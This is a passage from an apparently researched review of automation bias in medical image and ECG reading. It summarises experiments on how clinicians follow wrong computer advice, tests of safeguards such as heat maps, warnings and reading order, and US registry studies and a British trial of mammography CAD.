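Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger experiment in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*. In it, 892 people from several professions read 30 tracings without a computer report and then the same 30 with one. On average, accuracy rose by 15.1% and the time per tracing fell by 52 seconds with the report, but participants had already seen the tracings by then, which could explain part of both changes. Accuracy rose by 19.9% among medical students and 10.9% among doctors training in cardiology. If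 people with less training gain more because they follow the computer more readily, they should also lose more when it is wrong. In Novotny and colleagues' experiment, both the gains and the losses were larger among the non-cardiology trainees, which fits this explanation.

However, the Czech cardiology trainees had only three years' experience on average, against a little over two for the others. The comparison may show an effect of specialty training, but it provides little evidence about senior cardiologists. Hospital records suggest that the relationship with seniority may not be simple. According to *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of the computer's reports and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, but those with more than 36 years changed only 28.4%. Frequent changes do not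 prove good judgement, since a doctor can also replace a correct report with a wrong one.

### Newer AI tools

Recent studies have mostly tested whether AI reads electrocardiograms better than doctors do. One program, Queen of Hearts, checks for signs of a blocked coronary artery that the usual STEMI criteria can miss. The SGEM (2026) describes a comparison of the program with 53 emergency physicians and 42 cardiologists on deliberately difficult tracings. Patel reports in *ECG Poker* that the program was right 88.9% of the time and the physicians about 66%.

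A smaller comparison, *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, reports both missed blockages and false alarms. Of 24 patients with a blocked artery, the program identified 23, and the majority view of five emergency specialists identified 16. Among 12 patients without one, the program raised four false alarms and the specialists raised one. If the specialists had copied the program, they would have found seven more blocked arteries but would also have raised three more false alarms. The doctors in these comparisons worked without the AI, so the results show only what they could gain or lose by following it, not how they would respond to its answers.

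In *Tell Me or Show Me*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) gave advice to 23 German hospital doctors and told them it came from a very good but imperfect algorithm. The researchers had supplied the advice themselves, and it was always correct. Even so, the doctors averaged only 80% with a written diagnosis, compared with 56% with the tracing alone. With coloured marks on the relevant parts of the tracing, they averaged 66%, which was not significantly different from the tracing alone.

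The written diagnosis improved doctors' answers, but eye tracking showed that it did not draw more attention to the evidence for those answers. Doctors spent 31% of their viewing time on the relevant parts of the electrocardiogram without help and 32% with the written diagnosis, compared with 50% when the researchers marked those parts. Some doctors said they interpreted the electrocardiogram themselves before considering the suggestion, but others may have just accepted it. The experiment could not distinguish between these approaches because it included no wrong diagnoses. Grundgeiger and colleagues recommend testing less reliable advice.

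Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the most informative recent experiment in *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection*. Six cardiologists, two of them still residents, judged 403 electrocardiograms for signs of cardiomyopathy, a group of diseases of the heart muscle. A month later, they read the same tracings in a new order, this time with a real AI's estimated probability and yes-or-no classification. On average, sensitivity rose by 10.9 percentage points and specificity by 5.6.

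Out of 2,418 readings, the cardiologists corrected 317 of their earlier mistakes and changed 100 correct readings to wrong ones. Ordinary inconsistency probably explains some of the changes in both directions, but the study had no group that read the tracings twice without the AI, which would have shown how many.

The mix of patients also favours the AI more than ordinary practice would. Nearly two-thirds of the tracings came from people with cardiomyopathy, compared with 2.4% in the largest hospital dataset that Ding and colleagues used. Where the disease is rare, most of the AI's errors are false alarms in healthy people, so the ratio of corrections to reversals could be quite different.

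An AI's cardiomyopathy score is also hard to check against the electrocardiogram. A doctor who doubts a printed "atrial fibrillation" can look for P waves, but the signs of early cardiomyopathy are often too subtle and scattered for a person to recognise, which is why AI is used. A cardiologist who sees nothing abnormal therefore has little reason to reject a high score or to order a scan after a low one. More careful reading would catch fewer of this AI's mistakes than of an older program's, so the cardiologist may have to rely on symptoms, family history or an ultrasound of the heart instead.

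## Experiments on reducing reliance on wrong advice

Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong advice, so researchers have tried changing what the computer shows, when it shows it and what readers know about its mistakes. A useful safeguard has to make readers reject wrong advice without making them reject good advice. Encouraging them to disagree more often could easily do harm. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), radiologists were wrong 70% of the time when they disagreed with a suggested BI-RADS category.

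### Heat maps and other explanations

A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the AI's output. In principle, a reader who sees that a high suspicion score is based on ordinary tissue has a reason to reject it. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, tested this with six breast radiologists at one centre. Each read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in three rounds at least a month apart, first without AI, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heat map. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had changed the category by one step in 30% of cases.

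In some cases the AI's category appeared before the radiologist had made a decision, and the researchers counted following a wrong category as automation bias. In other cases the radiologist decided first, and the researchers counted changing a correct decision to match the AI's wrong one as anchoring bias. This use of the term is unusual because the misleading information arrives second. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, define anchoring as fixating on initial information despite later evidence.

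Automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the altered cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them. Anchoring bias fell from 33.9% to 17.2%. After statistical adjustment, the odds ratio for automation bias with heat maps was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.38, which is a larger effect, so the estimate depends heavily on the adjustment.

The order of the rounds is a more serious problem. The heat maps came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time and had already used the AI once. If they had become more sceptical of the AI, or more practised, the improvement would look like an effect of the heat maps.

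The experiment may also have favoured heat maps. AuntMinnieEurope describes changes to the AI's categories but not to its heat maps. If the heat maps still reflected the AI's original analysis, they could conflict with a false category and give the radiologist a reason to doubt that category. When a real AI makes a mistake, the same network produces both the category and the heat map, so they are more likely to agree. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heat map can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing.

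Six radiologists are enough to show that changing the display might help, but not to estimate how much it would help radiologists elsewhere. The comparison by experience is even weaker, because each level had only two radiologists. Without heat maps, the least experienced pair showed automation bias in 41.7% of altered cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%, a difference of seven readings out of 60. The researchers present the study as a demonstration that such bias can be changed, not as an estimate of how often it occurs in screening.

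Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested explanations on far more radiologists and found no significant benefit. Their 92 participants read 15 mammograms online and gave each breast a category. They were shown suggestions, supposedly from an AI, that were wrong for eight of the 30 breasts. One group saw only the suggestions, a second could also open a heat map, and a third could open a heat map and a chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass. A senior radiologist had drawn the heat maps by hand.

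Radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they could. They looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. Across all groups, they chose the correct category for 78% of breasts when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. As in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, part of that gap could be because the cases with wrong suggestions were harder. Radiologists chose too low a category 73% of the time when the suggestion was too low, and too high a category 58% of the time when it was too high, but there were only four wrong suggestions of each kind.

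A heat map may do little to help readers catch a wrong category, because it shows where the AI found something, while the category rates how suspicious the finding is. A reader can agree with the AI about the location and still accept the wrong category. This makes it harder to explain the large reduction in Pesapane and colleagues' study by the heat maps alone. But the larger study also has weaknesses. Its radiologists were split into seven groups, including four that tested attitudes to AI, so each group was small and the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The radiologists also used their own screens, and 71% had no previous experience with CAD or AI.

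### Warnings about the computer's mistakes

The study compared four groups of radiologists to test whether their opinion of AI affects how they use it. Before reading the mammograms, one group watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, another watched one about its weaknesses, a third watched one covering both, and the fourth watched no video. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly. A general video may be too remote from individual decisions to help, since it doesn't show readers which suggestions are wrong.

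More forceful warnings have had some effect on people without medical training. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports three experiments at the University of Warwick, each with 40 volunteers. The volunteers learned to recognise a few example masses, which the researchers had pasted onto normal mammograms. Red boxes from a simulated CAD system marked 60% of the masses correctly. For another 20%, the only box was in the wrong place, and for the remaining 20% there was no box.

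In the first experiment, half of the volunteers read that CAD greatly helps people find cancers, and half read that it could cause them to miss one if used incorrectly. The two groups performed about equally well. In the second, the researchers told one group to use CAD's red boxes and told the other, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The group told to ignore the boxes missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms over boxes on normal mammograms. It still found as many of the correctly marked cancers as the other group, apparently because a red box is hard to ignore even when people try.

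The second experiment's results are only just significant (p = 0.04 for missed cancers and 0.03 for false alarms). Half of its mammograms contained cancer. When Kunar and Watson lowered this share to 10% in the third experiment, the warning again reduced false alarms but no longer reduced missed cancers. Neither experiment had a group with neutral instructions, so some of the difference could come from encouraging one group to trust CAD rather than from warning the other.

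The warning also did not measurably improve detection of cancers with no box. This may be because it told people to disregard boxes, and on a mammogram without one they needed to search harder instead. The volunteers in the second experiment answered in under two seconds on average, so they probably did not search much harder.

The wording of the advice may matter too. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the boxes with a line of text beside the mammogram and tested four versions on 152 volunteers. Some volunteers saw a message only when the computer suspected cancer. Others saw a message on every mammogram, with "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" when the computer did not suspect cancer. Volunteers missed more cancers when every mammogram had a message, and the gap in misses between flagged and unflagged cancers was wider.

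If radiologists respond in the same way, an explicit "Cancer Absent" message is more dangerous than no message. Newer systems that give every examination a score would then be a concern, although a score of 4 out of 10 is less emphatic than "Cancer Absent". Participants missed the fewest cancers overall with the version that displayed "Cancer Present" and otherwise showed no message. Patterson and Kunar recommend testing this version with clinicians. However, a different group used each of the four versions, and one group missed more cancers with a warning message than without one, which the researchers could not explain.

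### Reading first and seeing the output second

For older CAD, the FDA set a reading order in which readers search the image themselves before they see the computer's marks. This should protect the first search, because the marks cannot yet draw the eye away from the rest of the image. It should also make readers aware of their own opinion before they see the computer's marks.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) had 20 volunteers each judge 1,000 mammograms twice, with cancer in 10% of them. The volunteers missed 29% of the cancers when the computer's boxes marking suspicious areas appeared with the mammogram. They missed 21% when they answered first, then saw the boxes and answered again. False alarms did not change significantly.

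Nearly all of this benefit came from cancers with a box in the wrong place. The difference for cancers with no box was not significant, and the volunteers missed more of the correctly marked cancers when they answered first (11% compared with 6%). Some may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

The benefit for wrongly marked cancers may not be real either. Volunteers only had to say whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so someone who overlooked the cancer and then believed the false box would get credit for finding it. The second look averaged about half a second, which fits accepting or rejecting the box better than searching again. But if volunteers had trusted false boxes more in this order, they should also have raised more false alarms on normal mammograms, and they did not.

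Pesapane and colleagues' results give less reason to rely on having radiologists read before they see the AI's category. Radiologists who read first changed a correct reading to the AI's wrong category in 33.9% of the altered cases, and those who saw the AI's category first followed it in 36.1%. The second rate includes cases in which the radiologist would have chosen that wrong category anyway, while the first counts only changes from a correct reading, so reading first may have protected them even less than the figures suggest.

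Knowing that CAD prompts will follow can also weaken the first reading. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people who expected CAD to follow looked at less of the image in their first search than people without CAD. No rule about the order of reading can remove this problem as long as readers know that prompts will appear.

### Showing advice only where the reader asks

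Another approach is to show computer advice only for areas the reader already finds suspicious. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation that hides all CAD marks until the reader clicks on an area. If CAD has detected something there, the workstation shows its outline and a suspicion score, while marks elsewhere stay hidden. This design is meant to help readers judge what they have noticed, not find cancers they have overlooked.

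Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms tested it on 120 cases. Forty contained a cancer that the original screening had missed but that was visible in retrospect. The researchers measured the average share of cancers that readers located correctly while falsely recalling no more than 10% of healthy women.

| Cancers correctly located | Without CAD | With CAD on request |
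|---|---|---|
| 4 radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% |
| 5 non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% |
| All 9 readers | 25.1% | 34.8% |

The improvement across the nine readers was significant (p = 0.012), and reading took about a second longer per case. Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists, and one of the four radiologists did worse with CAD. The researchers also used a formula to average each reader's own score with CAD's score for the same place. For the radiologists, this gave 32.7%, better than they did when they combined the two themselves, which suggests that they gave CAD too little weight.

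On average, readers left half of the false marks unopened, so those marks could not mislead them. The design protects readers less when CAD misses a cancer. If a reader clicks on a faint mass and nothing appears, that negative result is specific to the mass, and it may be more persuasive than the absence of a prompt on a whole mammogram. CAD missed seven of the 40 cancers, but the researchers did not report separately how readers handled them.

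In another experiment, Kunar let volunteers decide, after their first answer on each mammogram, whether to see the boxes. They chose to see them only 34% of the time. Compared with always showing the boxes, this reduced false alarms from 30% to 17% but raised the share of missed cancers from 26% to 32%. The two experiments test slightly different safeguards, because this system revealed all its boxes at once and the workstation did not. In both, however, readers can benefit from correct advice only if they choose to see it.

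### Lowering the threshold for a mark

If missed cancers do most of the harm, developers could lower the AI's threshold so that it also marks less suspicious areas and misses fewer cancers. Taib and colleagues recommend considering this when setting thresholds, but they used only one threshold, so they did not test whether a different one would have helped.

The trade-off depends on how well readers dismiss the extra marks. Suppose 50 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, and a lower threshold reduces the number the AI misses from five to three. If a missing mark lowers the reader's chance of finding a cancer by 32 percentage points, as Taib and colleagues found, readers would find about 0.6 more cancers. Suppose the lower threshold also marks the mammograms of another 500 healthy women. If readers recall an extra 2% of them, ten healthy women will have needless tests, or about 16 for each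 additional cancer found. That is slightly better than the rate of about 21 false recalls per cancer in the illustrative screening table at the start. If readers recall an extra 10%, there will be about 80 false recalls for each additional cancer found.

This calculation assumes that readers would treat marks the same way after the change. They might not, because each mark is weaker evidence of cancer when marks appear more often, as radiologists learned with older CAD. A mammogram without marks also becomes more reassuring when the AI rarely misses anything. Readers would tolerate a low threshold more easily if marks appeared only on request. The workstation's threshold allowed an average of two false marks on each normal image, but readers saw only the ones they clicked on.

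### Electrocardiogram support that shows evidence

Electrocardiographs print a diagnosis, so safeguards for electrocardiogram reading have mostly been attempts to replace or delay it. Cairns, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation*, did both. The reader first works through the tracing and records its features in their program, which then compares these answers with diagnostic criteria and lists every diagnosis for which at least half of the criteria are met. The reader therefore has to examine the tracing before seeing any advice. A list should also make it harder to fix on one answer, and Novotny and colleagues offered four proposals for the same reason.

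Forty-nine people, including junior doctors and students, took part, but 14 did not complete readings with both methods. Participants were right in 42.6% of conventional readings and 51.4% of readings with the program, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.19). Even this apparent gain is doubtful, because in the paper's breakdown of 139 readings by number of suggestions, from one to 12, only 58 (42%) were correct. The suggestions included the right diagnosis in only 53 of the 139 readings.

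Reading a tracing with the program also took about ten and a half minutes, compared with under two minutes the usual way. Practice shortened this by about two minutes, but it would still be far too slow for a paramedic assessing a possible heart attack.

A less obvious weakness of the design is that it can reinforce a reader's own mistake. If a reader misses the P waves and records that there are none, the program may suggest atrial fibrillation because of that error. The reader could then take the suggestion as confirmation, although it contains no new evidence about the tracing. Ordinary computer interpretation can reveal such an error because the machine measures the waves itself. Cairns and colleagues suggest having the computer fill in some of the features, which would save time but bring back the risk that readers accept its measurements unchecked.

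Grundgeiger and colleagues tested coloured marks that also left the diagnosis to the doctor. The marks drew attention to the relevant parts of the tracing but did not significantly improve doctors' answers. Doctors who spent longer looking at those parts were no more accurate, so many of their mistakes probably came from not knowing what the pattern meant.

The marks were also unpopular. Many of the doctors found them distracting and hard to ignore, and said they interfered with their usual way of reading. They rated their sense of autonomy at 2.9 out of 5 with the marks and 3.5 with the tracing alone. Fourteen of the 23 preferred the written diagnosis, which was also the only format that clearly improved accuracy. This weakens the case for showing doctors evidence instead of a diagnosis. However, all of the advice in this experiment was correct, and marks in the wrong place might mislead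 doctors in the same way as false prompts on a mammogram.

### How the safeguards compare

The mammography experiments give more evidence about wrong marks and categories than about missing marks, although missing marks caused some of the largest losses in experiments with radiologists.

| Safeguard and study | Who took part | Effect on wrong marks or categories | Effect on unmarked cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
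| Heat maps (Pesapane and colleagues) | 6 radiologists | Followed about half as often | Not reported separately |
| Heat maps, feature charts, videos (Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues) | 92 radiologists | No significant change | Not tested |
| Blunt warning (Kunar and Watson) | 79 untrained volunteers | Fewer false alarms | No significant change |
| Answering before seeing marks (Kunar) | 20 untrained volunteers | Fewer misses, same false alarms | No significant change |
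| Marks only where the reader clicks | 4 radiologists, 5 others | Half of false marks never seen | Not reported separately |

The experiments with volunteers can suggest which designs are worth testing in a trial, but not how much radiologists would benefit from them. A radiologist searches for many kinds of abnormality, compares several images and may spend a minute on a case. Radiologists can also reject a false mark by recognising harmless tissue, which volunteers who have learned a few example masses cannot do as well. This difference would remain even if, as Kunar argues, experts and novices share the same basic mechanisms of visual search.

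Several other measures are so far only recommendations. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane and colleagues propose that radiologists record their impression before seeing the AI's, and that teaching focus on cases where the two disagree. Such a record would let a hospital find out how often radiologists change a correct reading after seeing the AI's, though it would not stop them from doing so. Conti and colleagues recommend training and standard procedures for using AI. The failure of the short videos suggests that general lessons about AI's weaknesses will not be enough, and that radiologists may need practice on the kinds of cancer their own system tends to miss.

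Hall reports that Clauser, the radiologist who warned about software updates, recommends regular local audits of AI. These audits would need to follow women after screening, because a cancer that both the AI and the reader miss does not appear in the records until someone diagnoses it.

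## What US screening records and a British trial showed about older CAD

In experiments, readers missed more cancers when CAD left them unmarked, but experiments on old mammograms cannot show whether CAD changed patients' outcomes. To find out, researchers have used US registries that link radiologists' decisions to later cancer diagnoses. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a registry study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007) reported that supporters of CAD attacked the study as soon as it appeared. The dispute lasted for years.

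### What changed when seven facilities adopted CAD

Seven of the 43 facilities began using ImageChecker during the 1998 to 2002 study period. Their radiologists read 84,900 mammograms before the change and 31,186 after it.

| Seven facilities in Fenton's 2007 study | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
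| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The first three changes were statistically significant, including the 19.7% rise in biopsies. The changes in sensitivity and cancer detection were not, but the study could easily have missed a real effect because only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer. Radiologists recalled 131 of them, about six more than they would have at the earlier rate. Fenton and colleagues estimated that reliably measuring the effect on sensitivity would require about 750,000 mammograms.

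They also estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. They seem to have treated the uncertain rise in sensitivity as real. The detection rates in the table imply about 600 extra recalls per additional cancer.

Fenton and colleagues concluded that CAD made interpretation less accurate, because the area under the curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. That comparison includes the 36 facilities that never adopted CAD, where radiologists had more experience and women were older and had denser breasts. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for unmeasured ones. At the seven facilities that adopted CAD, the figures look more like a greater willingness to recall women than a loss of skill, since they give a score of about 2.1 on Meyer and Kuchar's accuracy scale both before and after adoption.

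Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist who has studied CAD, objected that the radiologists were still learning to use it. Fenton replied that the facilities had used it for 18 months on average, and that leaving out the first three months made little difference. His team also found no sign that CAD's effects faded with time.

### Larger studies with smaller effects

Fenton's team published a second study in 2011, using 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities, of which 25 had adopted CAD. The CAD group now included 1,013 cancers, according to NEJM Clinician. At the facilities that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, much less than the three-point drop in the 2007 study. The two studies are not independent, because they drew on the same network of registries and covered some of the same years.

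*CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011) reports that unadjusted detection fell from 3.6 to 3.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms after facilities adopted CAD. The fall disappeared when the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics and the year of the mammogram. *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (MDedge, 2011) gives adjusted odds ratios of 1.01 for detection and 1.06 for sensitivity, neither significant. Radiologists using CAD were also no more likely to find invasive cancers while they were small or at stage I.

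A third study, in 2013, followed 163,099 women aged 67 to 89 through Medicare records. Women screened at sites with CAD had 17% higher odds of being diagnosed with ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts. Their odds of an invasive cancer diagnosis were the same as those of women screened at other sites. Among women without breast cancer, those screened with CAD had 28% higher odds of further mammograms and 10% higher odds of a biopsy.

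The 2013 study also contains some of the best evidence in CAD's favour. HealthDay's *Computer-Aided Detection Tied to Increase in DCIS Diagnoses* reports that, among women with invasive cancer, the odds of finding it at stage I or II rather than stage III or IV were 27% higher with CAD. However, the larger 2011 study, which included younger women, found no improvement in stage at diagnosis.

### Digital mammograms and radiologists who read both ways

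Defenders of CAD also complained that Fenton's data were old. In Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, the radiologist Michael Linver says the technology has improved greatly since 2006. Lehman and colleagues partly answered this objection by studying digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists in their study read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it.

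| Lehman's comparison | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| All cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| DCIS found per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Cancers missed per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Only the difference in DCIS was statistically significant. The adjusted odds ratio for sensitivity was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.10). If sensitivity without CAD is 87.3%, this interval runs from a loss of about seven percentage points to a gain of about one.

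The two groups of women differed in how recently they had been screened, which could have affected the comparison. In the CAD group, 73% of the mammograms came from women who had also had one about a year before, compared with 58% in the other group. Frequent screening removes the cancers that are easier to see, so those that remain are harder to detect. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77% for women last screened about a year earlier and 88% for those last screened about two years earlier. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for time since the last mammogram, along with age, ethnicity and other factors.

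The researchers could not adjust for radiologists' experience, so they separately analyzed 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. These radiologists' sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, a statistically significant difference (odds ratio 0.53). Their specificity was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without it.

The size of this loss is very uncertain. The confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.97, so from a sensitivity of 89.6%, the fall could be anywhere from less than half a percentage point to 18 points. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common in these as in the rest of the group without CAD, there were about 226 cancers among them, and the radiologists missed about 24. At the sensitivity they had with CAD, they would have missed about 38, so the apparent harm is based on a difference of roughly 14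 missed cancers.

Comparing each radiologist's readings with and without CAD removes differences in skill between radiologists, but not differences between sites. Many of these radiologists used CAD at one site and not at another, and the sites may have had different patients, equipment or workloads. Lehman and colleagues also note that radiologists may have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms. They call the lower sensitivity a concern but advise caution because it comes from a subgroup.

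### Why the records cannot identify automation bias

Even if CAD did lower sensitivity, the registries do not show whether automation bias was the reason, because they do not record what CAD marked on each mammogram. They give only the net result of the balance formula used earlier, so the gain on marked cancers cannot be separated from the loss on unmarked ones.

Suppose that CAD marks 90% of cancers and sensitivity falls by two percentage points, as in Lehman's main comparison. That fall could arise in at least three ways. Marks might have no effect on sensitivity for the cancers CAD marks, while the lack of a mark lowers it by 20 points for the rest. Marks might instead raise sensitivity by three points for marked cancers, while the lack of a mark lowers it by 47 points for unmarked ones. Or the lack of a mark might do no harm, and sensitivity might fall by about two points for marked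 cancers because false prompts distract readers. Only the first two would be automation bias, and the third would need a different remedy.

Some radiologists worried about the effect of missing CAD marks. Carl D'Orsi, a co-author of the 2007 study who also held shares in ImageChecker's manufacturer, warned readers not to drop a suspicious finding because CAD had left it unmarked. In 2011, Wendie Berg suggested that radiologists might be getting complacent about subtle masses and asymmetries, even though they knew CAD was worse at marking these than specks of calcium. Neither could test the suspicion with registry data. If a registry stored the marks, researchers could check whether radiologists who used CAD missed more of the visible but unmarked cancers than similar radiologists without it.

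The studies also point to different kinds of harm. The clearest problem in the 2007 study was extra recalls, which would be errors of commission if false marks caused them. In the 2015 study it was lower sensitivity among the 107 radiologists, which would fit errors of omission. Radiologists may have followed many false marks at first and later learned to dismiss them. That would fit the shrinking loss of specificity, which went from three points to half a point to nothing.

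But if individual radiologists had learned in this way, the effect should have changed as they gained experience. Fenton's team found no such change in 2007, and Lehman and colleagues got similar results when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD. The facilities, the software and the move from film to digital images could also explain the contrast. Chance could too, at least for sensitivity, since the 2007 estimate with CAD had a confidence interval of 77% to 89%.

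### One reader with CAD or two readers without it

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems. Britain had a practical reason to run one, because its screening programme uses two readers for each mammogram. A second reader raises cancer detection by 4% to 13%, but costs more and needs scarce staff, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Mammo CAD, double reading each have advantages; neither infallible*. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues tested whether CAD could replace the second reader in their trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008).

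Researchers in the British trial randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, to a single reader with CAD, or to both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Nearly all the women had both, which let the researchers compare the two methods on the same mammograms.

| Women who had both methods | Two readers | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 199 of 227 | 198 of 227 |
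| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

One reader with CAD found almost exactly as many cancers as two readers, but recalled about 140 more women. This could be an acceptable trade for a programme with too few readers. The trial did not test a single reader without CAD, so it does not show whether CAD makes a reader better or worse. In the United States, where single reading is normal, the comparison that matters is between one reader with CAD and one without.

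If a second reader increases the number of cancers found by 4% to 13%, one reader alone would have found roughly 176 to 191 of the cancers, while the reader with CAD found 198. CAD may therefore have helped, as Gilbert and colleagues suggest, but this estimate takes the value of a second reader from other studies.

Automation bias could also have occurred without changing the totals much. In a follow-up, *Mammographic Features of Breast Cancers at Single Reading with Computer-aided Detection*, James, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) report that double reading and single reading with CAD both led to recall for 170 of the 227 cancers. Only the two readers caught another 29, and only the reader with CAD caught the other 28. The reader with CAD could have missed some of the 29 by trusting the absence of a mark, while correct marks helped that reader catch some of the 28.

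The 170, 29 and 28 cancers add up to the full 227, so the count leaves out any cancer that both methods missed. The sensitivities of about 87% are therefore shares of detected cancers and are not comparable with the US figures, which include cancers diagnosed in the year after screening. If a missing CAD mark led one reader to overlook a faint cancer that the other two also missed, the trial would not have counted it.

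The trial's design may also have kept readers more alert than usual. *Flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011), a report of a talk by Robert Nishikawa, explains that Gilbert's readers knew CAD output would be missing for a small fraction of cases, so they could not safely skim a mammogram and wait for the marks. Nishikawa considers this a clever way to prevent a careless first reading, but routine use of CAD has no such safeguard.

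Few other studies made the same comparison well. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, excluded 49 of the 53 articles it assessed in full.

### Thousands of false marks for one extra cancer

CAD often marked the cancers that Gilbert's readers missed. *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* reports that the reader with CAD passed over 16 correctly marked cancers. If those 16 are among the 29 cancers that only the two readers caught, trusting a missing mark could explain at most 13 of the 29. The reader with CAD would then have missed more of these cancers by ignoring correct marks than by trusting missing ones.

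Ignoring a correct mark is easier to understand given how rarely a mark is useful. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD makes 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer it finds. Their estimate assumes the most optimistic claim for CAD, that it raises the number of cancers found by 20%, or about one extra cancer per 1,000 women.

A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year would see between 4,000 and 8,000 false marks and about two useful ones. CAD would also mark most of the other cancers, but the radiologist would have found those anyway. If the true gain is 5%, a figure Nishikawa gives for more recent studies, a useful mark would appear about once every two years. With useful marks this rare, hardly anyone could learn which marks deserve attention, and a radiologist who dismissed every unexpected mark would almost always be right.

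Taking marks more seriously also leads to more needless recalls. If a radiologist recalled women for just 1% of the false marks, there would be 20 to 40 needless recalls for each extra cancer found, even with the 20% gain. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey with a result near the low end of this range. Among 12,860 women, CAD raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49 and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%, or about 19 extra recalls per extra cancer. Fenton's estimate of 157 was about eight times as high.

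The CAD marks that could help most are among the easiest to dismiss. Gilbert's readers ignored correct marks on 12 of 31 subtle cancers, and on four of seven areas of distorted tissue but only six of 117 masses. A marked subtle cancer looks much like marked harmless tissue. Readers may also doubt CAD because it is inconsistent. In a study by Destounis, described in Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, the software marked 65% of masses in only one of the two views.

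Gilbert's team found no link between the number of marks on a mammogram and whether readers ignored a correct one, though false marks nearby might be expected to make that more likely. With only 16 ignored cancers, the team could have missed a link. Readers' distrust may also have come more from their overall experience of CAD than from the marks in front of them.

### The case for CAD

Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that Fenton's 2007 results showed a benefit. DCIS made up 37.4% of the cancers found with CAD, compared with 28.1% before it, and Feig said that most DCIS found on mammograms would progress to invasive disease. The later studies also found more DCIS with CAD, so the increase is probably real. It also fits Destounis's study, in which the software found 90% of calcifications, a common sign of DCIS, but only 61% of masses.

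It is harder to say whether finding more DCIS helps women. Fenton replied that many of these growths may develop so slowly that they would never cause trouble, or that ordinary screening would find them in time. He distinguishes, in Yee's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, between a woman in her 40s, for whom treatment is more likely to prevent a later invasive cancer, and an 80-year-old, for whom the benefit is doubtful. If CAD helps women by catching cancers before they become invasive, invasive cancers should eventually become less common, but none of these studies followed women long enough to test that.

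Nishikawa defends CAD by arguing that comparing cancer detection before and after a facility adopts it will hide most of its benefit. In his example, 100 new cancers appear each year. Radiologists miss 20 of them without CAD and 10 with it, and they find every missed cancer a year later.

| Nishikawa's example | Cancers present | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year before CAD | 120 | 100 | 20 |
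| First year with CAD | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| Later years with CAD | 110 | 100 | 10 |

Detection rises for one year and then returns to 100, because fewer cancers remain from the year before. With CAD, ten women a year still get their diagnosis a year sooner, so the flat detection rates in Fenton's and Lehman's studies are weak evidence that CAD was useless.

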